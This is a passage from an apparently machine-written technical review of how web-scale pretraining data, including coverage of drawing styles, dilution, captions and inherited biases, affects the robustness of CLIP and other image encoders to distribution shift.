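Mayilvahanan and colleagues then tested whether lookalikes in LAION explain the advantage. They measured the similarity of two images as the cosine similarity of their CLIP features. On ImageNet-Sketch, CLIP's zero-shot accuracy was 35% for sketches whose nearest LAION neighbour had a similarity of 0.38, and up to 69% for sketches with a copy in LAION. This correlation alone is weak evidence that lookalikes raise accuracy, because common objects in ordinary poses may be both easier to recognise and more frequent on the web.

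They therefore removed images and retrained CLIP from scratch. They started from about 200 million LAION pairs, left after removing duplicates within the collection, and added the ImageNet training set with simple captions. They removed a LAION image $x$ if, for any test image $t$,

$$s(t, x) > \max_{x' \in \text{ImageNet}} s(t, x').$$

For example, if the closest ImageNet photograph to a test sketch has a similarity of 0.6, every LAION image with a similarity above 0.6 to that sketch is removed. After this step, LAION resembles the test set no more closely than ImageNet does. The table gives zero-shot accuracy.

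| LAION images removed | ImageNet | Sketch | R | V2 | A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.7% | 50.2% | 72.9% | 59.7% | 23.3% | 44.0% |
| 8.3 million closest to ImageNet-Sketch | 68.3% | 44.8% | 69.4% | 59.5% | 22.7% | 44.1% |
| 5.7 million closest to ImageNet-R | 68.7% | 46.9% | 69.5% | 59.6% | 23.4% | 45.1% |
| 12.4 million closest to any of the six tests | 68.1% | 44.1% | 67.9% | 58.6% | 22.2% | 44.4% |

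Removing lookalikes of ImageNet-Sketch images from CLIP's pretraining data lowered its accuracy on that test by 5.4 points. An ordinary ImageNet-trained model with the same ImageNet accuracy would score about 14% on the sketches. CLIP's effective robustness, which is its accuracy above that baseline, fell from about 36 points to about 31, so the lookalikes explain only a small part of it.

In another experiment, they kept only the 100 million LAION images most similar to the six test sets. CLIP trained on this subset averaged 50.7% accuracy across the six tests, the same as when trained on all 200 million images. The other 100 million images therefore did not raise average accuracy on these tests, though they might have helped with other tasks. When they removed images unlike ImageNet in a related experiment, accuracy on handwritten digits and house numbers fell in several cases.

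On Waterbirds and CelebA, they report only that zero-shot accuracy tended to be higher on test images with closer LAION neighbours. They did not retrain CLIP to test how lookalikes affect spurious correlations.

### Removing drawings and paintings altogether

The 2023 experiment removed sketches that closely resembled the test images but left many others, as its authors pointed out. Removing a whole style requires a classifier that can recognise the style in any image. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, built one:

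1. They labelled 19,000 LAION images and 12,000 test images as natural, rendition or ambiguous. Natural images, mostly photographs, keep fine texture, while renditions such as sketches and paintings simplify or flatten it.
2. They trained classifiers on 13,000 of the LAION images and chose strict cutoffs, at which 98% of the validation images assigned to each style belonged to it.
3. They applied the classifiers to the same 200 million LAION pairs. This gave 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions, and they left out the rest.
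4. They removed images of the wrong style from the test sets as well, because many were mixed. About 11% of the labelled DomainNet "photographs" were renditions.

They then trained CLIP models from scratch on 57 million pairs with different mixtures of styles. The accuracies below are zero-shot averages over the cleaned test sets, five with natural images and seven with renditions.

| Pretraining data, 57 million pairs | Natural tests | Rendition tests |
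|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million replaced with renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million replaced with renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Models trained without renditions were less than half as accurate on renditions as models trained on a random LAION sample, but slightly more accurate on natural images. Increasing the dataset size did not close the gap on renditions. On most rendition tests, models trained on 4 million to 57 million natural image-text pairs had about 0.4 times the accuracy of models trained on LAION samples of the same size.

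Removing renditions from the pretraining data brought CLIP's effective robustness on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R much closer to that of ImageNet-trained models, but made almost no difference on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. Training on renditions therefore can't explain CLIP's robustness to unusual photographs.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not balance the kinds of object in the two collections, and the random sample also contained many ambiguous images, so some of the difference may come from content rather than style. Labelling errors seem a smaller concern, because when two more people relabelled 3,000 images, the majority label matched the original for 93% of them.

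The 2023 and 2024 results differ because the experiments removed different images. Using the new classifiers, the team found at least 11 million renditions left in the 2023 dataset after the removal of lookalikes. That dataset might have contained no close match for a particular sketch of a dog, but it still contained millions of other drawings, so a model trained on it could combine what it had learned about drawings with what it had learned about dogs from photographs. Together, the experiments show that CLIP can recognise sketches without close matches in its pretraining data, but does so far less well when that data contains no drawings.

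### How much is generalization

Coverage means that the pretraining data include the test's style or subject. Generalization, in this section, means accuracy on images that the data do not cover. The experiments of Kempf and colleagues, described earlier, help separate the two. Compared with training mostly on photographs, adding four other non-photographic styles but no sketches brought a gain of nearly 11 points on sketches. Adding sketches of the test classes brought another 14, for a total of about 25. In the same test for clip art, adding clip art of the test classes brought about 9 points.

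Coverage and dataset size can also work together. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found in 2024 that models trained on more natural images needed far fewer renditions in their training data to reach a given accuracy on renditions. Natural images alone helped somewhat, but much less than the same number of renditions.

*Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) reports that CLIP's accuracy on new combinations of familiar objects depended predictably on how often each object appeared in the pretraining data. This held across architectures and dataset sizes. A larger dataset can therefore help with combinations it doesn't contain by giving more examples of each object.

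Researchers have also tried to make a trained model forget a style instead of retraining it from scratch. In *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP's image encoder until a small classifier could not distinguish DomainNet images from random noise, while continuing ordinary training on other image-text pairs. Zero-shot accuracy on DomainNet sketches was 45.5%, compared with 57.2% for a control model given only the ordinary training. Accuracy also fell on DomainNet photographs, from 80.7% to 73.3%, and on ImageNet, from 52.0% to 48.8%, so some of the loss on sketches is probably due to general damage to the encoder.

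Son and colleagues also fully fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and tested it on 33 datasets. The fine-tuned model did worse on datasets less like ImageNet, with a correlation of −0.76 between unfamiliarity and performance. Their measure of unfamiliarity combined images and class names. The image part alone had a correlation of only −0.10 with performance, so unfamiliar classes may have mattered more than unfamiliar style.

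### Images that pretraining had matched with their labels

An encoder may also have seen many similar images without learning what they show. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025) propose the Alignment Hypothesis. It predicts that a model will be accurate on a new domain after fine-tuning if, and only if, pretraining had already placed the images close to the text of their correct labels. They measure this closeness before fine-tuning:

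$$\mathrm{AlignmentScore}(I, T) = \frac{f_I(I) \cdot f_T(T)}{\|f_I(I)\|\,\|f_T(T)\|},$$

where $f_I$ and $f_T$ are CLIP's image and text encoders, $I$ is the image, and $T$ is a phrase such as "a photo of a dog".

They computed the score for the five DomainBed datasets with an OpenCLIP model pretrained on LAION-400M. They labeled images scoring at least 0.21 "in-pretraining" and the rest "out-of-pretraining". They then trained models on all but one domain of each dataset, mostly with full fine-tuning, and measured accuracy separately on the two groups of images in the remaining domain.

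| Model | In-pretraining | Out-of-pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 79.0% | 48.1% |
| Ordinary full fine-tuning | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| CLIPood, which keeps the model close to its pretrained version | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| Reference model, also trained on the test domain | 91.0% | 75.8% |

The two parts differ greatly, as the hypothesis predicts. But a low score could also mean that an image has the wrong label or is hard to recognise. Teterwak and colleagues checked samples of 100 images from each range of scores in each dataset. They found too many wrong labels among images scoring below 0.15, so they removed the images in that range, including 12% of VLCS and 8% of DomainNet. They also removed images scoring above 0.4, which often contained the label as written text.

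This cleaning was incomplete. Between 0.15 and 0.20, a range entirely within the out-of-pretraining part, 23% of the sampled Terra Incognita images were still mislabeled, compared with 12% for Office-Home, 11% for DomainNet, 3% for VLCS, and 0% for PACS.

The reference model gives a better idea of how much image difficulty affects accuracy. It had trained on the test domain, so the style was familiar, yet it was 15 points less accurate on the out-of-pretraining part than on the in-pretraining part. CLIPood trailed the reference model by 6 points on the in-pretraining part and 19 points on the out-of-pretraining part. Most of that difference comes from Terra Incognita. On the other four datasets, CLIPood trailed by an average of less than 1 point on the in-pretraining part and about 8 points on the out-of-pretraining part. On the out-of-pretraining part of Office-Home, CLIPood beat the reference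 model, 63.9% to 61.9%, so difficult images or wrong labels probably explain most of the low accuracy there.

The names of the two parts are also somewhat misleading, because the score is closely related to whether CLIP could already classify the image zero-shot and does not depend on a search of the pretraining data. When Teterwak and colleagues instead split the images by similarity to their nearest LAION neighbour, accuracy differed much less between the two parts. On PACS it was 97.2% for the more similar part and 95.6% for the less similar part, and on VLCS the less similar part was slightly easier. Terra Incognita was the exception, with 60.6% for the more similar part and 42.9% for the less similar part.

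A test with DINOv2 suggests that many low-scoring images are hard for encoders in general. DINOv2 was pretrained without captions, but after fine-tuning it was 87.4% accurate on the in-pretraining part of Office-Home and 58.9% accurate on the out-of-pretraining part, close to OpenCLIP's 90.7% and 60.0%. Teterwak and colleagues suggest that this is because both encoders learned from similar web data. Crowded scenes may be another reason, since alignment tended to be lower when the labelled object took up less of the image. Either way, adding similar images to a pretraining dataset may not help much if the encoder doesn't learn the relevant objects from them.

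### Newer pretraining datasets and harder tests

Recent developers usually remove near-copies of test images, but some also select pretraining images that resemble standard benchmarks. *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (2026) describes how DINOv2's curation process filtered out images that overlapped with test sets, then searched the web for images similar to those in curated collections such as ImageNet. *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025), which introduces Web-DINO, describes the resulting 142 million images as "closely aligned with downstream classic vision evaluation tasks". This may be one reason why probes on DINOv2 usually outperform probes on Web-DINO, even though Web-DINO's pretraining dataset is larger.

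Counts of similar images depend on how researchers measure similarity. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (2026) compared SLAKE, a set of medical images with questions, to figures from published medical articles. With one encoder, 19.8% of SLAKE's images had an extremely close neighbour, but with another only 4.2% did. The matches weren't exact copies, so they show that the images came from similar sources. *FineVision* (2025) checked a large open image-text collection against 66 test sets, using a similarity cutoff of 0.95. Such a strict cutoff catches near-copies but not images that only share a style with the test images.

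Another approach is to create test images that are unlikely to exist on the web. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that the blur, noise and compression in an older robustness test, ImageNet-C, are common in web images. They designed six artificial distortions, such as rebuilding a photograph from tiles of other pictures or covering it with stickers. By a standard measure of distance between image collections, the new images were about 70 from LAION, and ImageNet-C's were about 40.

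A large image transformer pretrained on LAION-2B and fine-tuned on ImageNet was 99.8% accurate at sorting undistorted images into 16 broad classes, but between 24.6% and 88.2% accurate on distorted ones. Training on the same distortions raised its accuracy to between 67.4% and 97.8%, so the distorted images still contained enough information to be classified more accurately. The best of 58 models nevertheless matched or beat the best of 19 human participants. Li and colleagues conclude that recent models have become better at handling unexpected images, beyond the distortions they have already seen. The results are evidence about unfamiliar inputs, but they don't isolate the effect of dataset size because the models also differ in size and architecture. They also don't test correlation shift, because the distortions don't change which labels go with which objects.

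### Coverage as a benefit and as a flaw

A developer who needs to classify sketches benefits from coverage. A larger random sample of the web contains more sketches, and the resulting accuracy is useful even if the encoder has seen similar images. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) acknowledges a similar argument about language models, that developers can aim to bring all common tasks into the training distribution. It replies that they should be open about doing so, and that even perfect interpolation between training examples may not amount to generalization. The developer should also credit the gain to coverage rather than dataset size, since in the 2024 experiment, replacing 13 million natural images with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions without making the dataset any larger.

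If a test is meant to measure how an encoder will handle a style that no one has thought to collect, the test styles must be absent from the pretraining data at every dataset size. The comparison of natural images with random LAION samples approximately meets this condition, and in that comparison a larger dataset did not reduce the relative disadvantage on unseen styles.

If an encoder learned to separate classes in both sketches and photographs because its pretraining data included sketches, correlation shift between the two styles really does fall for a linear probe. But it would be wrong to attribute that reduction to dataset size alone, or to expect it for styles missing from the pretraining data.

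The low correlation shift that Chen and colleagues found for CLIP on PACS may partly reflect the many drawings and paintings on the web. Their comparison of two Swin-B encoders is harder to judge because the 2024 audit did not cover ImageNet-22K. Only about 1% of ImageNet-1K images are renditions by the classifiers' ordinary cutoffs, so the larger dataset might have helped by adding drawings.

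## Proposed mechanisms and what theory can show

Coverage accounts for some of the gains from larger web datasets, but more pretraining data might also help frozen features transfer in other ways. It could dilute spurious correlations, make the pretraining task harder, make useful features easier for a probe to use, or supply images that link one domain to another. In the simple models theorists have analysed, most of these benefits depend on what the extra data contain, and some raise out-of-distribution accuracy without lowering correlation shift. Pretraining can also create correlation shift, because an encoder can learn spurious correlations from its pretraining data.

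### Dilution

Dilution is the idea that a large dataset mixes so many settings that no background remains correlated with one kind of object. Suppose a collection has equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds, and the background matches the bird in 90% of its photographs.

| Pretraining data | Photographs | Background matches bird | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source A | 100,000 | 90% | 10,000 |
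| Source A, ten times as large | 1,000,000 | 90% | 100,000 |
| A, plus 100,000 from source B (50% match) | 200,000 | 70% | 60,000 |
| A and B, plus 100,000 from source C (30% match) | 300,000 | 57% | 130,000 |
| A, plus 100,000 from source D (98% match) | 200,000 | 94% | 12,000 |

Enlarging source A leaves the correlation at 90% and only reduces the sampling error of that figure, $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1/n}$, from about 0.09 percentage points to 0.03. Adding B and C weakens the correlation, but adding D strengthens it.

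A larger sample contains more counterexamples in absolute terms, which can matter for rare combinations. If one photograph in 200,000 shows a pelican in a desert, a sample of 100,000 has a 39% chance of including at least one, and a sample of a million has a 99% chance.

Nguyen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a simple linear model. An image is a vector $x = y\theta + \text{noise}$, where the label $y$ is 1 or −1 and the direction $\theta$ depends on the data source. The classifier's weights are roughly the average of $yx$ over $n$ training images. Suppose two test distributions have signal-to-noise ratios $\rho_1^2$ and $\rho_2^2$, and their directions make angles $a_1$ and $a_2$ with $\theta$. The two accuracies then satisfy

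$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_2) \approx m\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_1), \qquad m = \frac{\rho_2 \cos a_2}{\rho_1 \cos a_1},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ stretches the accuracy scale much as the logit does. The slope $m$ doesn't contain $n$, so more images from one source move a model along a fixed line. For a mixture of two sources, the slope lies between their separate slopes.

In the bird example, let the average waterbird in source A have a shape value of 1 and a background value of 0.8 (0.9 minus 0.1), and let the average landbird have the opposite values. In source B, the average background value is 0. The out-of-distribution test reverses A's backgrounds, and the noise is the same everywhere. The slope is then 0.22 for A, 1 for B and 0.52 for an equal mixture. At 90% in-distribution accuracy, out-of-distribution accuracy would be 61% for A, 90% for B and 75% for the mixture.

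Zero-shot CLIP models behaved similarly. When Nguyen and colleagues averaged the outputs of two models, one trained on YFCC and one on LAION, the result fell on the same line as a single model trained on both sources. In the linear model, averaging outputs and mixing data are equivalent. Nguyen and colleagues also proved that filtering a dataset to favor images whose labels agree with an existing, more robust model raises the slope, though never above that model's. A smaller dataset could therefore give a more robust classifier.

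Adding a data source can even create a spurious correlation that neither source had. If a disease is more common at one hospital than at another, pooling their scans makes the marks left by each hospital's scanner predictive of the disease, like the stains in the pathology example. *When More is Less* (Compton, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that adding a hospital's data to the training set often made medical-image classifiers worse for this reason, even when it made the training data more like the test data. Balancing the data helped only in some cases.

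Dilution also does not change the probe's training data, so the probe benefits only if the encoder has learned to represent birds more accurately or more separately from their backgrounds.

### Harder pretraining tasks

More classes might help an encoder because a simple spurious feature can't distinguish many of them. With $K$ equally common classes, a classifier that uses only a feature with $b$ values is right at most $b/K$ of the time. If the feature is background and its only values are land and water, the limit is 100% for two classes, 20% for ten and 0.2% for a thousand. An encoder that separates a thousand classes must therefore learn much more than the background, although this doesn't require it to discard the background.

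*Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (Hong, Cui and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of this for a two-layer network. The proof treats each image as a collection of patches. Some patches contain a feature common to the whole class, such as an ear shape that separates cats from dogs. Others contain a feature of one subclass, such as a breed, and the rest are noise. Hard test images lack the common feature and contain faint traces of the wrong class.

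If the training labels are only "cat" and "dog", the network learns the common feature well but not the breed features, each of which appears in only a fraction of the images. Its error rate approaches zero on easy images but not on hard ones. If the same images have breed labels, the common feature can't separate the breeds, so the network learns the breed features too, and its error rate approaches zero on both easy and hard images.

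Hong and colleagues pretrained image transformers on ImageNet-21K with labels at different levels of detail, then fine-tuned them on ImageNet-1K. Accuracy rose with the number of pretraining classes. An earlier version of the work, *Towards Understanding the Effect of Pretraining Label Granularity* (2023), adds that the classes must form a meaningful hierarchy and fit the downstream labels.

The theorem doesn't cover correlation shift directly. It assumes that the pretraining and downstream images come from nearly the same distribution, and its hard images mostly lack a useful feature rather than contain a strong misleading one. It also holds the set of images fixed, so it supports adding classes, not adding images of existing classes.

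The experimental evidence is mixed. More classes greatly reduced the tunnel effect in Harun and colleagues' linear probes, but Ramanujan and colleagues found no effect on robustness in camera-trap photographs when they traded off the number of classes against the number of images per class.

Uselis and colleagues found that training on more combinations of properties changed the features in three stages. With few combinations, the networks relied on spurious features. With more, the features distinguished the properties but did not combine additively. Each property contributed its own vector to the sum only when the combinations were highly diverse. An encoder can therefore contain the right information before a linear probe can apply it to new combinations.

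### Feature scale

Pretraining could change which feature a probe uses without adding or removing any information. Suppose an encoder represents shape as $c$ or $-c$ and background as $g$ or $-g$. Shape always matches the label, which is 1 or −1, and background matches it in 90% of the training photographs. A probe with weights $w_s$ and $w_b$ minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(y - w_s s - w_b b)^2\right] + w_s^2 + w_b^2,$$

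where $s$ and $b$ are the two feature values. The last two terms are the regularization penalty, which discourages large weights. In the table, a feature's contribution is its weight times its scale, and the probe follows the larger contribution when the features disagree.

| Shape scale $c$ | Background scale $g$ | Shape contribution | Background contribution | Accuracy with backgrounds reversed |
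|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 10% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 100% |
| 2 | 5 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 100% |
| 5 | 5 | 0.91 | 0.07 | 100% |

In the first row, the probe follows the background even though shape predicts the label perfectly. This is the bias toward high-variance features that Holstege and colleagues remove by whitening. It depends on the strong penalty, and with a penalty a tenth as strong, the probe would follow shape in every row.

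The correlation shift of the features, $F_{\mathrm{cor}}$, is zero in all four rows because the shape value alone determines the label in both domains. The first probe still loses 80 points, all from changed density, because the photographs it misclassifies become more common. A larger pretraining dataset could therefore prevent this loss by making shape features larger, without changing the measured correlation shift.

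*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) studies a related property, availability, which is roughly how easily a network can pick up a feature. In both theory and experiments, networks could rely more on an available feature than on a less available one that predicted the label better. Changing the size, colour or fineness of a background changed how readily models used it.

It is unclear whether larger pretraining datasets generally make object features larger relative to spurious ones. In pathology, Kömen and colleagues could identify the source hospital from the ten directions of greatest variance in the features of both UNI and Phikon, although UNI was pretrained on about 17 times as many slides.

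### Geometric and statistical skews

A probe can rely on the background even when shape predicts the label perfectly, the two features are equally large, and the penalty is tiny. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, trace this to two properties of the training data, which they call geometric and statistical skews.

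In the simplest case, shape and background are each a single number, 1 or −1. If the training data contain any photographs whose background doesn't match their label, the smallest weights that classify every photograph with a margin of at least 1 are 1 for shape and 0 for background, so the classifier ignores the background.

Real shapes take many numbers to describe. Nagarajan and colleagues converted images of handwritten digits into random features and found that classifying more of them required larger weights. They suspect that larger samples include harder digits. Shape weights that fit only the few counterexamples, $w_{\min}$, can therefore be much smaller than shape weights that fit every image, $w_{\mathrm{all}}$. The cheapest solution is then to use the background for most images and small shape weights for the counterexamples. This difference in size is the geometric skew. If $r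 = \|w_{\min}\| / \|w_{\mathrm{all}}\|$, the weight on the background satisfies

$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w_{\mathrm{background}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1.$$

If $r$ is 0.04, the background weight is at least 0.6. Reversing the background then lowers an image's margin by at least 1.2, which is enough to turn a margin of 1 into an error. If $r$ is 0.8, the weight is at most 0.25.

The statistical skew comes from stopping training after a finite time. The first steps of gradient descent push the weights towards the average of the label times each feature. If the background matches the label in 90% of examples and both features have scale 1, that average is 1 for shape and 0.8 for background. Later steps reduce the background's contribution relative to shape's, but the gradients shrink as the fit improves. The ratio of background to shape therefore falls only in proportion to $1/\ln t$, where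 $t$ is training time, so halving it means roughly squaring the training time.

To isolate this effect, Nagarajan and colleagues trained networks on images in which a planted feature matched the label half the time. They then duplicated the matching images until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates add no geometric skew because they don't change which weights separate the classes. The networks still relied more on the planted feature after the duplication.

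Better pretraining could reduce the geometric skew. If an encoder gave all waterbirds similar shape features, small weights would fit them all and $r$ would be closer to 1. The experiments used random features and networks trained on the task itself, so they don't show whether a larger pretraining dataset has this effect. The statistical skew would remain, because it comes from the downstream data and how long the probe is trained.

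### Links between domains

Theory on contrastive learning gives the clearest account of how frozen features can transfer to a new domain. Contrastive methods such as SimCLR train an encoder to produce similar features for two altered versions of the same image and dissimilar features for versions of different images. A small crop of a clock photograph with its colours removed may look much like a crop of a clock sketch, and such overlaps link the two domains.

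*Connect, Not Collapse* (Shen, Jones and colleagues, 2022) works through an example with sketches and photographs of clocks and butterflies. Let $\alpha$ be the strength of the link between images of the same object in different styles, $\beta$ the strength between different objects in the same style, and $\gamma$ the strength when both differ. Images that share both object and style have the strongest link, $\rho$. The encoder has room for only three features, so it drops the weakest of the four patterns below. The last two columns give the strength of each pattern for two invented sets of link strengths, both with $\rho = 10$.

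| Pattern | Clock sketch | Butterfly sketch | Clock photo | Butterfly photo | $\alpha, \beta, \gamma$ = 3, 2, 1 | $\alpha, \beta, \gamma$ = 1, 3, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 16 | 16 |
| Style | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 8 | 10 |
| Object | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 10 | 6 |
| Mixed | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 6 | 8 |

With the first set of links, the encoder drops the mixed pattern. A linear probe trained only on sketches uses the object pattern and classifies every photograph correctly. With the second set, the encoder drops the object pattern, so the probe has to use the mixed one. It still classifies every sketch correctly but gets every photograph wrong.

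In both cases the encoder keeps the style pattern, so sketches and photographs share no feature values. Diversity shift is therefore 1 and correlation shift is 0 in both, but accuracy on photographs is 100% in one case and 0% in the other.

Shen and colleagues prove a general version for many classes. Transfer works if $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both greater than $\gamma$ and less than $\rho$. The bound on the error in the new domain then falls in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of images per class and domain. More pretraining data can therefore help when the links meet these conditions, but the theorem gives no reason to expect more data to correct links that don't.

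Their experiments used full fine-tuning. Across 12 pairs of DomainNet styles, estimates of the links explained 78% of the variation in their measure of transfer, with links between styles mattering most. On Living-17, removing the images that did most to link the domains reduced accuracy in the new domain more than removing the same number at random. Adding unlabelled images from related domains raised average accuracy from 44.9% to 51.7% on DomainNet and from 75.1% to 82.0% on Living-17. These additions changed both the size and the content of the pretraining data.

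*Beyond Separability* (HaoChen et al., 2022) needs weaker assumptions. Each class in the new domain must have substantially stronger links to the same class in the old domain than to any other class there. Images within a class must also be well connected to one another. The links between domains can be weak, but the pretraining data must include unlabelled images from the new domain, so the theorem does not cover styles absent from pretraining.

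The proof uses a special linear classifier. It computes the average feature vector $b_i$ of each class $i$ and assigns an image with features $f(x)$ to the class with the highest

$$f(x)^\top\, \Sigma^{t-1} b_i,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the features. With $t = 1$, this simply compares the image with the class averages. A larger $t$ gives more weight to directions in which the features vary more. HaoChen and colleagues compared it with an ordinary linear probe on the same frozen features, testing both on new subtypes of each class.

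| Classifier | Living-17 | Entity-30 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary linear probe | 54.7% | 46.4% |
| Class averages, $t = 1$ | 67.4% | 62.3% |
| Class averages, $t = 2$ | 72.0% | 65.1% |

The class averages were less accurate than the probe on the original subtypes, so the accuracy gap shrank considerably without any change to the encoder. The extra weight on high-variance directions also helped, whereas whitening helps on Waterbirds by removing their advantage. Both results can be right because high-variance directions can reflect either the background or links between images of the same class, depending on the pretraining and the task.

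### Captions

Image-text pretraining could weaken spurious features because captions describe details that class labels leave out. To match a photograph of a brown cow with its caption, CLIP has to distinguish it from photographs of black cows, and the grass doesn't help if it appears in all of them.

Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift*, analyse this with linear encoders. In their first model, the object feature varies much more than the background feature, and the two almost always agree in training. In one case, the zero-shot classifier gives the object twice the weight of the background. When the background becomes random, this classifier is at least 81% accurate, close to the 85% maximum for any classifier, while ordinary supervised learning reaches at most 67%. On images where object and background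 disagree, the zero-shot classifier is 69% accurate and supervised learning at most 33%. If the captions name the object but do not describe its variation, the zero-shot classifier's accuracy on these images falls to about 50%.

The second model concerns features shared between classes. Images labelled "tree" may all show green leaves, while bare trees appear only in the background of images labelled "wolf" or "ski slope". A supervised classifier does not learn from those background trees, but CLIP can if the captions mention them. In one example, the spurious feature is ten times as strong as the useful one, and both appear in other classes at a third of their usual strength. Supervised accuracy is at most 60%, while the theorem guarantees 100% zero-shot accuracy for CLIP with more than about 3,600 classes. A broader dataset could therefore help by including images in which features appear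 without the others that usually accompany them.

Xue and colleagues trained small networks on top of frozen encoders, using either captions or labels. The caption-trained models had higher effective robustness on shifted versions of ImageNet, but their out-of-distribution accuracy was only similar to that of the label-trained models because their in-distribution accuracy was lower. Replacing the captions with class names reduced the benefit. Xue and colleagues therefore dispute Fang and colleagues' view that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from its varied images.

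They also state that the benefit requires zero-shot use, which fits Radford and colleagues' finding that a linear probe loses effective robustness. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) reports a similar drop for a linear probe on CLIP in a test that compares images with strong and weak spurious cues.

### Biases inherited from pretraining

The mechanisms above could all make frozen features more useful, but an encoder can also carry spurious correlations from its pretraining data into a downstream task that has none. In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) tested this by adding a yellow square to some of the dog photographs in ImageNet. They pretrained ResNet-18 networks on the altered dataset, froze them, and trained linear probes on other datasets with no yellow squares. When a square was added to the test images, the probes misclassified many that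 they had classified correctly without it.

Full fine-tuning reduced the effect but didn't remove it. Salman and colleagues then added squares at random to the downstream training images, so the square no longer predicted any label. This corrected the fully fine-tuned models, but the probes remained partly sensitive to the square.

A probe can't separate two things that the encoder has merged. Suppose the only useful feature is 1 for dogs and −1 for cats, and a yellow square adds 2. A dog without a square and a cat with one then both have the value 1. The probe can be at most 75% accurate, even if half of its training images of each animal have squares. The encoder has also created correlation shift, because the value 1 always means "dog" in a domain where no image has a square and always means "cat" in a domain where every image has one.

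Naturally occurring correlations in the pretraining data also transferred to the final models. Salman and colleagues pretrained networks to classify faces as old or young on data that overrepresented older men and younger women. Probes trained on a balanced set of men and women were still more likely to classify men as old. In another test, the pretraining photographs showed people with dogs but not with cats. People in a photograph still affected the final models' predictions after training on photographs without people.

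The squares also directly test dilution. Marking a larger share of the pretraining dog images with the square made the original network more sensitive to it. After transfer, however, sensitivity had no clear relation to that share, and even a small share was enough to transfer the bias. Making a spurious correlation rarer may therefore not remove it from frozen features.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* (2025) models a similar process in language models. When text is collected selectively, otherwise independent factors become correlated, so the model learns to predict answers from a factor that doesn't determine them and continues to do so on new tasks. In this account, the selection causes the correlation, so collecting more text in the same way would not remove it.

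### Experiments that would separate the mechanisms

Each experiment below changes one thing, freezes the encoders and compares linear probes in and out of distribution.

| Mechanism | What to change | What to keep fixed | Expected result if the mechanism matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilution | Draw the pretraining images from one source or from several with weaker correlations | Number of images, classes and training steps | Several sources give higher accuracy on counterexamples, while enlarging one source changes little |
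| Harder tasks | Pretrain with broad or detailed class labels | The images and training steps | Detailed labels help, even after balancing the probe's training data |
| Feature scale | Whiten the features of encoders pretrained on small and large random subsets | The encoders and the probe's training data | Whitening removes most of the larger subset's advantage |
| Geometric skew | Pretrain on random subsets of different sizes, then measure $r$ for each encoder | Network, training steps and the probe's training data | $r$ moves closer to 1 as the subset grows, and accuracy on counterexamples rises with it |
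| Links between domains | Remove images that link two styles, or the same number at random | Number of images and training steps | Removing the links causes a larger loss in the new style |
| Captions | Replace full captions with class names | The images and training steps | Zero-shot effective robustness falls, while probes change much less |
| Inherited bias | Plant a mark on a fixed share of one class, then enlarge the dataset | Share of marked images and the probe's training data | Probes respond to the mark at every dataset size |
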